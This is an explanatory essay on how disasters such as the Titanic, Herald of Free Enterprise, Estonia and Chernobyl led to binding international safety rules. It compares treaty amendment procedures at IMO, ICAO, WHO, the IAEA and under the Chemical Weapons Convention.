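# Do disasters produce binding international rules mainly where an international organization already exists?

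## How can an international organization make rules that bind states?

International safety rules have often followed disasters, but states have adopted binding rules within months of some accidents and epidemics and none after others. One explanation is that binding rules come quickly, or at all, mainly where the field already has a standing organization, meaning a permanent intergovernmental body with member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. On this view, shipping, aviation, nuclear power and health get binding rules after disasters because each has such a body, with a mandate, experts and a procedure for changing rules. A field without one gets at most soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and declarations that states endorse but are not legally obliged to follow.

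No international organization legislates as a parliament does. A treaty rule binds a state only if the state has consented to it in some form. But organizations have changed the form that consent takes and how long willing states must wait for the others.

### From an agreed text to a legal duty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general law on making treaties and divides the process into steps. One step is adoption, the formal decision that fixes the text but does not by itself bind any state. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Elsewhere, it requires the consent of every state that helped to draw up the text.

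Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state either. Most treaties with many parties let a state sign "subject to ratification", and until it ratifies, its only obligation is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. *Conventions*, an explanatory page by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, traces this two-step arrangement to a time when communications were slow and a government wanted to check that its envoy had not exceeded his instructions. Many governments now use the interval to pass the legislation they need. A state ratifies, and so finally consents to be bound, normally by sending a document to the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty's records. A state that missed the period for signature can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

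A treaty binds the states that have accepted it from the date it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers civil nuclear power plants on land and was adopted at a conference at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), needed 22 ratifications. Seventeen had to come from states with at least one reactor that had already sustained a chain reaction, so that the treaty could not take effect only among states with nothing to regulate. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The organization where a treaty was adopted may still lack the power to enforce it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), for example, has no such power and depends on governments to enforce its conventions on ships.

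A treaty can take many years to enter into force after it is adopted. The Vienna Convention was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. The present version of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea and the main treaty on merchant ship safety, was adopted in November 1974 and entered into force in May 1980, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960 and 1974*, a history of the treaty on the World Meteorological Organization's website. The claim that states "responded within months" can therefore be true of adoption but badly wrong about when anyone had to comply.

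Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lists signature, ratification and accession as ways for a state to consent to a treaty, then adds "or by any other means if so agreed". States can therefore agree in advance that their silence will count as consent to later changes, which is faster than ratifying each one. When a new safety rule binds a government that never voted for it or ratified it, the legal basis is the consent the government gave when it joined the parent treaty.

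### Three routes from a disaster to a binding rule

States can negotiate a new convention on any subject, without being limited by an older treaty. They can do so inside a standing organization or at an ad hoc conference, which they call for one negotiation and then dissolve. Some choose a framework convention, a treaty of general duties to which they later add detailed protocols or annexes. But each state has to ratify separately, and a state that does not join is not bound. An organization can host the negotiations even if its founding treaty does not mention making conventions. Watanabe (1987), in *Multilateral conventions*, notes that the IAEA's Statute does not expressly mention it, yet the Agency's members adopted two conventions there five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

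An amendment to an existing treaty has an advantage over a new treaty because the parties, the definitions and usually the inspection arrangements already exist. How quickly it takes effect depends on what the treaty requires after adoption. Under explicit acceptance, an amendment takes effect only after enough states have accepted it. IMO notes that when the threshold is two-thirds of the parties and a treaty has many parties, an amendment can need more acceptances than the treaty itself needed to enter into force. None of the amendments that states adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the previous version of SOLAS ever received enough acceptances.

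In aviation and health too, amendments adopted by an existing international organization have waited years for states to approve them. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, is the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its official edition records that on 10 May 1984 the ICAO Assembly adopted an article against the use of weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The article came into force more than fourteen years later, on 1 October 1998, and only for the states that had ratified it. A footnote in WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) concerns an amendment adopted by the Eighteenth World Health Assembly, which had still not come into force when amendments from the Fifty-first Assembly had.

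Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. States that want the rule, or have no view on it, do not need to act.

The remaining route is for an organ of the organization, such as its assembly or council, to adopt a regulation itself. States do not need to ratify the regulation, because the founding treaty already gives the organ's decision legal effect. WHO's Health Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them in time. ICAO's Council adopts aviation standards under a comparable power, but states have a looser duty to follow them.

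### The same replies under two procedures

A numerical example shows the difference between explicit and tacit acceptance. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, and a meeting of them adopts an amendment after a disaster. By the deadline for replies, 40 governments have approved the amendment, 10 have objected, and 100 have not replied. Those 100 do not necessarily oppose it. Some may have few or no ships or reactors, and others may have parliaments that are busy with other matters.

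Article VIII of SOLAS, which South Africa reprints in a schedule to its *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, contains both procedures. Amendments to the treaty's main articles and the first chapter of its annex require explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, or 100 of 150. With only 40 approvals, the amendment binds no state, including the 40 that approved it. The 10 objections do not affect this result.

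The rest of the annex, which contains the technical rules, is amended by tacit acceptance. An amendment fails only if more than one-third of the parties object, which means at least 51 of 150. If 40 approve, 10 object and 100 stay silent, the amendment is accepted, and six months later it enters into force for every state except the 10 objectors. The 40 approvals have no effect, because states that stay silent are counted as accepting.

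An amendment also fails if the objecting states, however few, have merchant fleets that make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ship size). If the 10 objectors were the largest flag states, they could stop the rule alone. A large minority of governments can therefore block an amendment, and so can a small number of governments with large enough fleets.

If a state objects to an amendment, parties that have accepted it need not recognise the certificates that the state issues to its ships on the matters the amendment covers. A ship without a recognised certificate may have trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself from the amendment for up to a year without losing recognition of its certificates.

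### What five treaties require

Majorities, thresholds and waiting periods vary considerably, even among organizations that people often mention together as models. The table covers the rules most likely to matter after a disaster. SOLAS decisions go to the "expanded" Maritime Safety Committee, IMO's committee on ship safety, which every party to SOLAS may attend, even if it doesn't belong to IMO. The rules for chemical weapons come from *Article XV Amendments*, the amendment clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans those weapons and has its own standing organization with an Executive Council and a Director-General.

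| Provision | Vote that adopts the change | Approval or objection needed afterwards | Waiting period | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS Article VIII: technical annex, except Chapter I | Two-thirds of parties present and voting, with at least one-third of all parties present | Fails if more than one-third of parties object, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | Two years, or a shorter period of at least one year; then six months | All parties except objectors |
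| SOLAS Article VIII: articles and Chapter I | Same | Two-thirds of parties must accept | No deadline; six months after the threshold | Parties that accept |
| Chicago Convention Articles 37, 38, 54 and 90: standards in annexes | Two-thirds of the ICAO Council | Fails if a majority of all parties disapprove | Three months, or longer if the Council so decides | All parties, but any state may depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO |
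| WHO Constitution Article 19: conventions | Two-thirds of the Health Assembly | Each member accepts for itself | None fixed; members must take action on acceptance within 18 months | Members that accept |
| WHO Constitution Articles 21 and 22: regulations | Simple majority of members present and voting | No number of rejections blocks the regulation | The period in WHO's notice to members | All members, except those that reject or enter reservations |
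| Chemical Weapons Convention Article XV: amendments | Majority of all parties, with no vote against | Every state that voted in favour must ratify | 30 days after the last of those ratifications | All parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention Article XV: technical changes to annexes | Executive Council recommends | One objection within 90 days sends the proposal to the full conference of parties | 180 days after notice of approval | All parties |
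| Convention on Nuclear Safety Article 32: amendments | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of all parties at a diplomatic conference | Three-quarters of parties must ratify | 90 days after the threshold | Parties that ratify |

The 10 objections in the invented example would have different effects in different rows of the table. They could not block an aviation standard, because that takes 76 disapprovals among 150 states. They could not block a WHO regulation either, and the other 140 members would have to follow it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection would end the silent procedure for a technical change, and a single vote against would defeat a full amendment. An amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety would need 113 ratifications, so 40 approvals would not be enough, as is also the case under the part of SOLAS that requires explicit acceptance.

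Where a state has less power to block a rule, it seems to have more freedom to opt out. WHO regulations are hard to block, but a member can easily reject one for itself. One state can hold up a technical change to the chemical weapons treaty, but once approved, the change binds every member unless it leaves the treaty. SOLAS falls between these two systems.

States have the most freedom to depart from a rule in aviation. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, may notify ICAO of the difference. When a standard is amended, the state has sixty days to do so. It is debatable whether such a standard is fully binding. The state must comply or declare that it does not, and the declaration has consequences, because an aircraft whose certificate records a failure to meet an airworthiness standard may not fly internationally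 without permission from each state it enters. Article 38 does not require states to notify ICAO when they depart from its "recommended practices".

Even tacit acceptance is slower than its reputation suggests. Amending SOLAS normally takes at least 24 months: six to circulate the proposal before the vote, twelve for objections, and six more before entry into force. In 1994 a conference of the parties agreed that such a conference could halve the objection period in exceptional circumstances, which, as WMO notes, reduces the total to 18 months. A resolution reprinted by the UK Government (2020) shows the mechanism in ordinary use. The Maritime Safety Committee determined that changes to the code on life-saving equipment would count as accepted on 1 July 2012 unless enough governments objected first, and would then enter into force on 1 January 2013 under Article VIII. A treaty paper from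 the UK Government (2026) contains the same formula in a later amendment. The procedure gives everyone a date on the day of the vote, so shipowners can plan equipment orders around it.

A new rule does not always apply to the kind of ship that caused the disaster, even after it enters into force. Unless an amendment expressly provides otherwise, a SOLAS rule on the structure of ships applies only to ships whose construction begins on or after the date the amendment enters into force, and existing ships remain under the old rule.

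### What the organization itself contributes

Having an organization combines several advantages that might be useful after a disaster, and it is possible to have some of them without the rest.

A mandate is the set of subjects on which an organization's founding treaty or its members allow it to act. It can be narrower for regulations than for conventions. WHO may adopt conventions on any matter within its competence, but Article 21 limits its regulations to five subjects, including quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease, and the safety of medicines in international trade. Preventing accidental injuries is one of WHO's functions but is not on that list, so binding rules on it would require a convention, which is a slower process. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention has a broader list, which runs from airworthiness to accident investigation and ends with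 any other matter of safety, regularity or efficiency that may "from time to time appear appropriate". If mandates determine whether disasters lead to binding rules, organizations should produce such rules more often after disasters within their subjects than after disasters just outside them.

Expertise means having people who can turn the finding of an accident inquiry into a rule that engineers or doctors can apply. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, whose members must have experience in the science and practice of aeronautics, recommends changes to the annexes. The Director-General under the Chemical Weapons Convention has 60 days to work out the consequences of a proposed technical change. But governments, companies and universities employ experts too, and an ad hoc conference can use them. An organization's main advantage here may be that it has drafts and data ready before the accident.

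An existing organization also has a settled membership and a regular meeting. The World Health Assembly meets every year, and the Executive Board or a majority of members can call a special session. States don't have to find a host country, decide whom to invite or agree on rules of procedure before they discuss the substance. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, by contrast, the regular review meetings can be up to three years apart. A party that requests an extraordinary meeting in writing needs the support of a majority of the parties, and the meeting may then be up to six months away.

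The last element is a procedure for changing rules, which belongs to the treaty more than to the organization. The IAEA provides the secretariat for the Convention on Nuclear Safety and has plenty of experts, but an amendment to that convention still needs ratification by three-quarters of the parties. Nuclear rules should therefore change about as readily as ship rules if a standing organization is enough by itself, and more slowly if the procedure makes the difference. An ad hoc conference also has a procedure, since the two-thirds rule in the Vienna Convention lets it adopt a text over the opposition of a minority, but it cannot treat a state's silence as consent unless that state has agreed to this. States could write tacit acceptance into a treaty with no organization behind it, but somebody would have to circulate the proposals and count the objections, as IMO's Secretary-General does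 under SOLAS.

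## How do shipping accidents become binding rules?

In shipping, we can separate the effect of an organization from the effect of its procedure, because states have made safety rules under three arrangements. At first they had no standing organization and called a conference whenever they wanted a treaty. Later they had IMO, but amendments to SOLAS still needed explicit acceptance. Since the 1974 version of SOLAS took effect, they have had both IMO and tacit acceptance of amendments to the technical rules.

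### From the Titanic to tacit acceptance

When the Titanic sank in 1912, it was allowed to carry 3,511 people but had lifeboats for 1,178. Of the 2,201 on board, 711 survived. After a British court of inquiry reported, Britain called a conference in London in 1913, and 13 countries sent delegations. They adopted the first SOLAS convention in 1914, but the First World War broke out and the treaty never entered into force. Cowley, a retired British transport official who had led his country's delegation to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, points out in *The International Maritime Organisation and national administrations* (1989) that the 1914 measures took effect only in 1933, through a second treaty.

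According to *The ISM Code* (Mendoza Garcia, 2001), shipping nations proposed a permanent maritime body in the nineteenth century but founded one only in 1948. Its founding convention took ten years to enter into force, so IMO did not become a working organization until 1958. The table shows the time between adoption and entry into force for the main SOLAS texts.

| Text | Arrangement | Adopted | Entered into force | Wait |
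|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS 1914 | Conference, no organization | 1914 | Never | – |
| SOLAS 1929 | Conference, no organization | 1929 | 1933 | About 4 years |
| SOLAS 1948 | Conference, no organization | 1948 | November 1952 | About 4 years |
| SOLAS 1960 | New treaty, IMO in existence | June 1960 | May 1965 | 4 years 11 months |
| Six sets of amendments | IMO, explicit acceptance | 1966–1973 | Never | – |
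| SOLAS 1974 | New treaty, IMO in existence | November 1974 | May 1980 | 5 years 6 months |
| 1981 amendments | IMO, tacit acceptance | November 1981 | September 1984 | 2 years 10 months |
| 1983 amendments | IMO, tacit acceptance | June 1983 | July 1986 | 3 years 1 month |
| First ferry amendments | IMO, tacit acceptance | April 1988 | October 1989 | 18 months |
| Second ferry amendments | IMO, tacit acceptance | October 1988 | April 1990 | 18 months |

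The failure of the 1914 treaty is weak evidence that states need an organization, because a world war intervened and the next two conferences, held before IMO existed, produced treaties that entered into force after about four years. The 1960 and 1974 treaties, adopted after IMO was established, took longer. That may be because more countries took part (18 sent delegations in 1929 and 71 in 1974), but these dates are not evidence that having an organization made governments ratify faster.

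The amendments of 1966 to 1973 are more informative. By then IMO had specialist committees, and its members adopted amendments six times in eight years. They were responding partly to fires on passenger ships off the American coast and partly to new kinds of vessel, such as gas carriers and very large tankers, that the rules for ordinary cargo ships did not suit. Too few states accepted the amendments for them to take effect, so states put them into the new convention of 1974. The changes adopted in 1966 did not become binding until 1980.

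The amendments may have had some effect before they came into force. In the discussion printed with Cowley's paper, G. Victory, who had worked on IMO rules for ten years, said that many countries had put them into national law without waiting. He said that practically all new passenger ships and car ferries built after 1970 complied with the 1969 set, and that an owner who ignored a draft rule risked hearing it quoted as good practice at an inquiry. Cowley replied that many owners did ignore the drafts. Britain had applied them early to its own ships, which caused great difficulty when foreign owners wanted to register ships in Britain that met only the rules in force internationally. He argued that the ratifications would have come much sooner if all owners and countries had been ready to comply.

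IMO stayed the same while its amendment procedure changed, and amendments that had stalled indefinitely began to take effect in about three years. This is fairly strong evidence that an organization is not enough by itself to produce binding rules. It doesn't show that an organization is unnecessary, because shipping offers no example of tacit acceptance without one. IMO's members also devised the new procedure after watching the old one fail, and states that met only at occasional conferences might have been slower to notice the problem or agree on a remedy.

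### The Herald of Free Enterprise

A roll-on/roll-off ferry, or ro-ro, has a vehicle deck that runs the length of the ship, with doors at the ends so vehicles can drive on at one port and off at the next. Most ships have bulkheads, upright walls that divide the hull and confine any water that gets in. Bulkheads across a vehicle deck would block traffic, so the deck is left open. Water that reaches it can spread along the deck and run to the lower side, and the ship may capsize within minutes.

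On 6 March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow door open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized. IMO (1997) reports 193 deaths, and Cowley reports 191.

Britain raised the accident at the next session of the Maritime Safety Committee, seven weeks later, and the committee made ro-ro safety a priority in its programme. In July Britain circulated draft amendments to SOLAS, in September it shared its full investigation report, and in October it submitted the drafts to IMO's Assembly, where all members meet. Britain also proposed extra committee sessions, offered to pay for them, and made £1 million available for research on ferry stability. Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, reconstructs these steps from IMO's records.

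A proposal normally takes much longer to reach a vote. It goes to a specialist subcommittee that meets about once a year, and in an example Cowley gives, roughly four years pass before the Maritime Safety Committee approves the final text. After the Herald accident, Britain sent its drafts to the subcommittees and, at the same time, to IMO's Secretary-General for formal circulation under SOLAS, so the compulsory six months' notice could run while the experts were still discussing the text. A majority in the subcommittees thought much of it too burdensome, but a working group found an acceptable version at the committee's session in April 1988, and the committee adopted it thirteen months after the accident.

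The amendments required indicators on the bridge showing whether doors that could let in a flood were closed. They also required television cameras or leak detectors at the doors, some means of watching the vehicle deck during the voyage, and emergency lighting that would work for three hours at any angle of heel. The committee unanimously shortened the period for objections to one year. IMO notes that it had never before used tacit acceptance to bring a rule into force in under two years. The amendments took effect on 22 October 1989, 31 months after the accident, although existing ferries had three more years to fit the cameras. Britain had applied its own rules to British ferries since January 1988 and to foreign ferries in its ports since March of that year.

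Tacit acceptance explains only part of this speed. Cowley argues that drafting a rule usually delays it more than the formal procedure does, and that shipowners and manufacturers may also need years to prepare. After the tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering in 1978, IMO's members needed more than three and a half years to write new rules on steering gear, because no ship in service had the kind of equipment they wanted. In the Herald's case, door indicators and cameras already existed, and Britain had done the drafting. Cowley knew of no other case in which a member state had submitted its own amendments for formal adoption in this way, so the Herald is evidence of how fast the system could work, but not of its usual speed.

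He also objects when people treat IMO as an independent decision-maker. Its staff of about 250 wrote reports, circulated papers and explained the issues to delegates, but member states, not the staff, proposed rules and decided when they would take effect. In his view, if IMO produced too few regulations, it was because its members had collectively decided they didn't need more. The organization gave Britain a place to bring its proposals and a procedure that could bind other states, but the proposals depended on a government that wanted them badly enough to do the work and pay for the meetings.

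Whether such a government emerges after a disaster depends partly on where the disaster happens and whose citizens die. Cowley writes that the British public knew all about the Herald but much less about the Tampomas II, a passenger ferry that sank in the Java Sea in 1981, killing 666 people. By then IMO existed and SOLAS already had tacit acceptance. In his table of SOLAS amendments, Cowley attributes the 1988 changes to British ferry proposals and links no amendment to the Tampomas II. The table is short and doesn't prove that nobody responded to the earlier accident, but it fits his view that governments act on public opinion at home.

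IMO's members had also made it hard to act without a disaster by agreeing to introduce new rules only where someone could show a "compelling need". Cowley thought that one accident with many deaths would persuade them more easily than a collection of near misses. Cost-benefit analysis was little help, because major accidents were too rare to provide enough data. States did, however, write safety codes for gas and chemical tankers before those ships had suffered a major disaster. The codes were voluntary at first and became binding through the 1983 amendments.

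### Rules that were already in draft

In October 1988 the Maritime Safety Committee held a special session, which Britain had requested and paid for, and adopted a second package of ferry rules. The most important, known as SOLAS 90, required that a passenger ship flooded after damage lean no more than 15 degrees, even before the crew took any steps to level it. Designers had to allow for wind, passengers crowding to one side, and lifeboats and rafts being launched on one side. Other rules required crews to lock the cargo doors and masters to determine the ship's trim and stability before departure.

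Work on the stability rule had begun several years before the Herald capsized. In 1982 another British ferry, the European Gateway, capsized after a collision, but it settled on its side in shallow water and only five people died, or six by Cowley's count. IMO's members began to revise the damage rules after that accident, and the Herald disaster led them to adopt the new rule sooner. It entered into force on 29 April 1990 and applied only to ships built after that date.

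Several other rules adopted after the Herald capsized were also in preparation before the accident. In June 1986 a subcommittee drafted rules for dividing the hulls of cargo ships, including cargo ro-ros, and governments were still sending in the results of trial calculations when the Herald capsized. The committee adopted those rules in May 1990. Another subcommittee was already rewriting the SOLAS chapter on cargo to make parts of a code on safe stowage mandatory, and states adopted that chapter in May 1991. Having drafts ready clearly saved the organization time, but counting every ferry rule of these years as a product of the Herald would exaggerate the disaster's effect.

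The same records show that the organization felt little urgency before 1987. In 1976 France submitted a comprehensive paper on ro-ro safety, which proposed, among other things, putting ro-ro cargo ships in a separate category and requiring their decks to stand higher above the water. In October 1977 the responsible subcommittee concluded that ro-ros needed no special treatment in the rules on stability and loading. In 1983 Norway supplied a study of 341 ro-ro accidents, in which 60% of the ships that capsized or sank after a collision did so in less than ten minutes.

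Some of IMO's work in these years relaxed the rules for ferries. Operators who carried lorries thought the bulkhead requirements were too strict, and in 1973 several delegations argued that lorry drivers should not count as passengers. The committee rejected this, but in 1975 the Assembly agreed that passenger ships could have watertight doors for vehicles in the bulkheads below the main deck, provided they met stricter requirements in other respects. The 1981 amendments made that change binding. Tacit acceptance speeds up any change the members have agreed on, including concessions to industry.

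Before the Herald disaster, IMO already had experts, evidence of the danger and a working procedure, but it seems to have lacked enough members who wanted strict rules for ro-ros.

Victory thought that even the first amendments after the accident were "purely cosmetic", because ferries still had an undivided vehicle deck that could flood from end to end. Cowley disagreed, saying that experts from several maritime countries considered the new stability standard almost too difficult to meet. But he conceded that a ferry could still capsize rapidly if damage exceeded the level the rules allowed for and water reached the vehicle deck.

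### A safety code for shipping companies

Britain's investigation had also faulted the company that ran the Herald. Lord Justice Sheen, who led the investigation, spoke of a "disease of sloppiness" in the company's management, according to IMO's *Safety management and safety culture*. In November 1987 the IMO Assembly passed a resolution asking the Maritime Safety Committee to write guidelines on how ferry operators should manage safety on board and on shore.

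In December 1987 Britain proposed a binding new SOLAS chapter that would require each company to name a person on shore to monitor the safety of its ships, and each ship to carry an operating manual. The United States liked the idea and suggested extending it to all ships. But in October 1988 the committee decided a binding chapter was premature. A joint working group with IMO's environment committee refused to mention a named person even in the guidelines, because its members thought shipping companies differed too much for one arrangement to suit them all. Britain put both requirements into its national law, and the Assembly adopted the guidelines without them in October 1989.

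A second disaster, a fire on the ferry Scandinavian Star, prompted Norway to tell the committee in May 1990 that the guidelines needed to become mandatory. The official investigation reached the same conclusion, and in 1991 the Nordic countries proposed a SOLAS chapter that would also require governments to check whether companies complied. The Assembly adopted revised guidelines that year, which now called for a designated person on shore.

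In April 1992 Japan and Greece, with support from other countries, objected to a binding chapter on legal grounds. They argued that SOLAS dealt with ships and was therefore the wrong treaty for regulating private companies. Greece also doubted that a government could certify a company that did its business in another country. The committee kept the code voluntary for the time being but agreed to make it mandatory step by step. In November 1993 the Assembly adopted it as a recommendation under the name International Safety Management (ISM) Code. The code requires a company to have a safety management system, with written procedures for important operations and emergencies, regular maintenance and internal audits.

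The last step was quick. A group of countries working by correspondence wrote a short SOLAS chapter that made the code compulsory. Denmark submitted it to a conference in May 1994 without the usual discussion in the Maritime Safety Committee, and the conference adopted it. The code became binding for passenger ships, tankers and some other types on 1 July 1998, more than eleven years after the Herald disaster, and for the remaining cargo ships in 2002.

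Tacit acceptance was available throughout those eleven years. States took about seven of them to reach agreement, and the conference then chose a date four years ahead. Moving from resolution to guidelines to mandatory chapter was slow, but it gave states a text to revise when they were ready to accept a duty. Five Nordic countries had also begun a joint project to test the guidelines in practice.

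Sharma argues that the Scandinavian Star did more than the Herald to shape the final code, and that without the fire the rules could not have become mandatory. The order of events supports the first claim, since members rejected the British proposals before the fire and accepted the same ones after it. The second claim is harder to establish, because members might have agreed without the fire, though probably later. Many shipping companies were adopting general quality-management standards at about that time, Japan had written a voluntary code much like Britain's, and the environment committee had recommended in November 1990 that the committee consider binding rules for oil tankers.

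### The Estonia and the water on the deck

The most expensive question after the Herald disaster was what to do about ferries already in service. In 1992 Britain proposed that they all meet SOLAS 90 by 2004. British estimates put the average cost at £650,000 a ship, and most governments thought the standard too high for existing vessels. Only Britain and Ireland kept insisting on it. The others adopted a slightly weaker version and gave shipowners up to eleven years to comply. In 1993 the countries concerned agreed to apply the full standard to existing ferries on most routes between Britain and the Continent.

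On 28 September 1994 heavy seas tore off the bow door of the ferry Estonia in the Baltic. Water collected on the vehicle deck, the ship rolled over and sank, and hundreds of people died. Six days later IMO's Secretary-General, William O'Neil, proposed that a panel of experts carry out a complete review of ro-ro safety. He proposed no rule, but he set the agenda before the members had formally met, which makes this a limited exception to Cowley's description of the staff. The Maritime Safety Committee set up the panel in December, and governments and the industry supplied the experts at no cost to IMO.

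The panel had only a few months, which was too little time for the cost-benefit analysis that normally accompanies such proposals. It was told to consider accidents that were unlikely but would have unacceptable consequences. It described water building up on the vehicle deck as the most dangerous problem for a ro-ro. British tests had shown that a ship built to SOLAS 90 should survive the prescribed damage in waves of up to 1.5 metres, and the panel wanted ferries to survive in rougher seas. It therefore proposed that new ships and, over a number of years, existing ones should meet the SOLAS 90 standard even with up to 50 centimetres of water on the vehicle deck.

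Britain supported the proposal and estimated what it would cost its own fleet, using a study of twelve ferries. The figures, as IMO reports them, were these:

| Change to British ferries on international routes | Average cost per ship | Cost for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the 23 ships below SOLAS 90 up to that standard | £1.024 million | £23.55 million |
| Meet the water-on-deck rule as well, all ships | £0.793 million | £28.55 million |
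| Total | – | £52.10 million |

The modifications would also leave less space for vehicles and lengthen the time in port. Moving from SOLAS 90 to the water-on-deck rule would cost about 5% of a ferry's gross annual revenue, including these losses and the yearly cost of the capital.

A conference of the parties to SOLAS met in November 1995, fourteen months after the sinking. It unanimously applied the full SOLAS 90 standard to existing ferries, with deadlines between 1998 and 2005. Most governments had rejected that standard as too high in 1992. The conference also tightened the rules on bow doors, escape routes, life-saving equipment and passenger lists, and required companies to keep passengers off the vehicle deck during the voyage.

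The conference never adopted the 50-centimetre rule, so tacit acceptance could not bring it into force. Several governments said that sea and weather conditions in their regions made the rule unnecessary, and a number of countries feared that many ships would have to be scrapped. Its supporters gave up trying to put it into SOLAS.

The supporters got a regional solution instead. Denmark, France, Italy, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Britain submitted a resolution that allowed two or more governments to agree on stricter stability rules for ferries on regular routes between their ports, and the conference adopted it. These rules could be no stricter than the requirements in the resolution's annex, which included the 50 centimetres of water. Governments planning an agreement had to notify IMO's Secretary-General and let other interested parties to SOLAS take part in the negotiations. The agreement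 could not enter into force until twelve months after the notification.

The governments that had proposed the 50-centimetre standard then concluded the Stockholm Agreement among themselves. It took effect on 1 April 1997, two and a half years after the Estonia sank, and made the stricter rule binding on ferries between ports in the signatory countries. Existing ferries on those routes had until 1 October 2002 to comply. Ferries elsewhere had to meet SOLAS 90 without allowing for water on deck.

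## Why did Chernobyl lead to new treaties when Fukushima did not?

In shipping, the IMO stayed the same while its members changed the procedure for amendments. Nuclear energy allows a different comparison, because the IAEA dealt with four accidents and its members responded differently each time. After Three Mile Island (1979), they wrote voluntary guidelines. After Chernobyl (1986), they adopted two treaties within five months. They adopted a voluntary code many years after Goiânia (1987), and an action plan and a declaration after Fukushima (2011). The IAEA existed in all four cases, so its existence cannot explain why the results differed.

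### Guidelines after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactive material escaped, and none of it harmed another country. Foreign governments studied the accident, and many revised their emergency plans and operator training, but they did not negotiate a treaty.

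Some international arrangements for nuclear emergencies existed before Chernobyl. Watanabe traces them to 1959, when the IAEA adopted a plan for helping members after accidents with radioactive materials. Four Nordic states signed a mutual assistance agreement with the Agency in 1963. In 1967 the IAEA circulated model agreements for other states, and from 1977 some European governments signed bilateral agreements on warning and assistance.

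*The IAEA Emergency Response System*, an undated article, credits Three Mile Island with prompting the Agency to review this work and issue guidelines. If so, the effect was slow. The United States made a proposal in 1981, and in February 1982 the Board of Governors, a group of member states that runs the Agency between the annual meetings of all members, asked for an expert study. In reply to an IAEA questionnaire that year, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident.

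The first result was the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984). They offered terms that two governments could copy into an agreement beforehand or accept quickly during an emergency. Using these terms did not in itself commit a state to give or accept assistance.

A year later, the IAEA issued INFCIRC/321, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). It advised neighbouring states on when to warn each other, what to report and how to plan together. The Soviet Union was one of 19 member states that sent experts or observers to the meetings that led to it.

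Few governments seem to have paid the guidelines much attention. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), published in the autumn after Chernobyl, people tended to set such documents aside because they might never need them. Many countries had applied some of the advice, to varying degrees, but the article argued that a legal instrument on early warning and emergency assistance would make the guidelines more visible and bind the states concerned.

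### Five months from accident to treaty

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and Moscow acknowledged the accident only after Sweden pressed it for an explanation. INFCIRC/321 did not require the Soviet Union to notify other countries, because it was only a model for agreements that states might choose to make.

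| Date | Step | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | Reactor explodes | 0 |
| 21 May | IAEA Board, in special session, decides to convene government experts | 25 |
| 21 July–15 August | Experts from 62 states draft two conventions | 86–111 |
| 25–29 August | Review meeting in Vienna hears Soviet experts on the accident | 121–125 |
| 22 September | Board sends the drafts to the General Conference | 149 |
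| 26 September | General Conference, in special session, adopts both | 153 |
| 27 October | Convention on Early Notification enters into force | 184 |
| 26 February 1987 | Convention on Assistance enters into force | 306 |

The experts finished drafting the treaties ten days before the review meeting began. They could do this because the treaties concerned warning and assistance, which a government can promise without knowing why a reactor exploded. Rules on reactor design would have been harder to write at that stage. According to the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which the Board sent to the special session, each country was "itself responsible" for the safety of its nuclear facilities. The draft left proposals for stronger safety work to a later review of the Agency's programme.

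The IAEA's Statute has no provision on drafting conventions, but this did not delay the work. The Board's report to the special session, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), records the experts' closing debate, in which several described how the work had started. Australia said it had played a major part in launching the negotiations in early May and praised the drafts that the Agency's secretariat had supplied. Austria credited West Germany with urging special sessions of the Board and the General Conference. The chairman was the Dutch ambassador to the international organizations in Vienna, and the vice-chairmen came from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany.

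The Soviet Union, whose reactor had caused the disaster, also wanted an agreement. Its expert presented the conventions as first steps towards the international regime for safe nuclear power that Mikhail Gorbachev had called for on 14 May.

Explaining what had changed since 1981, the American expert said his government had been interested in such conventions for some time, but the international community had not been ready to adopt them until the previous few months. The same organization had therefore had a proposal from a leading member, and later two sets of guidelines, without producing a treaty. Chernobyl seems to have made governments willing to accept an idea that already existed.

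### From guidelines to obligations

The 1986 conventions reused much of the guidelines' wording, and often the main change was from "should" to "shall". Readers can compare the conventions with the guidelines clause by clause using the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

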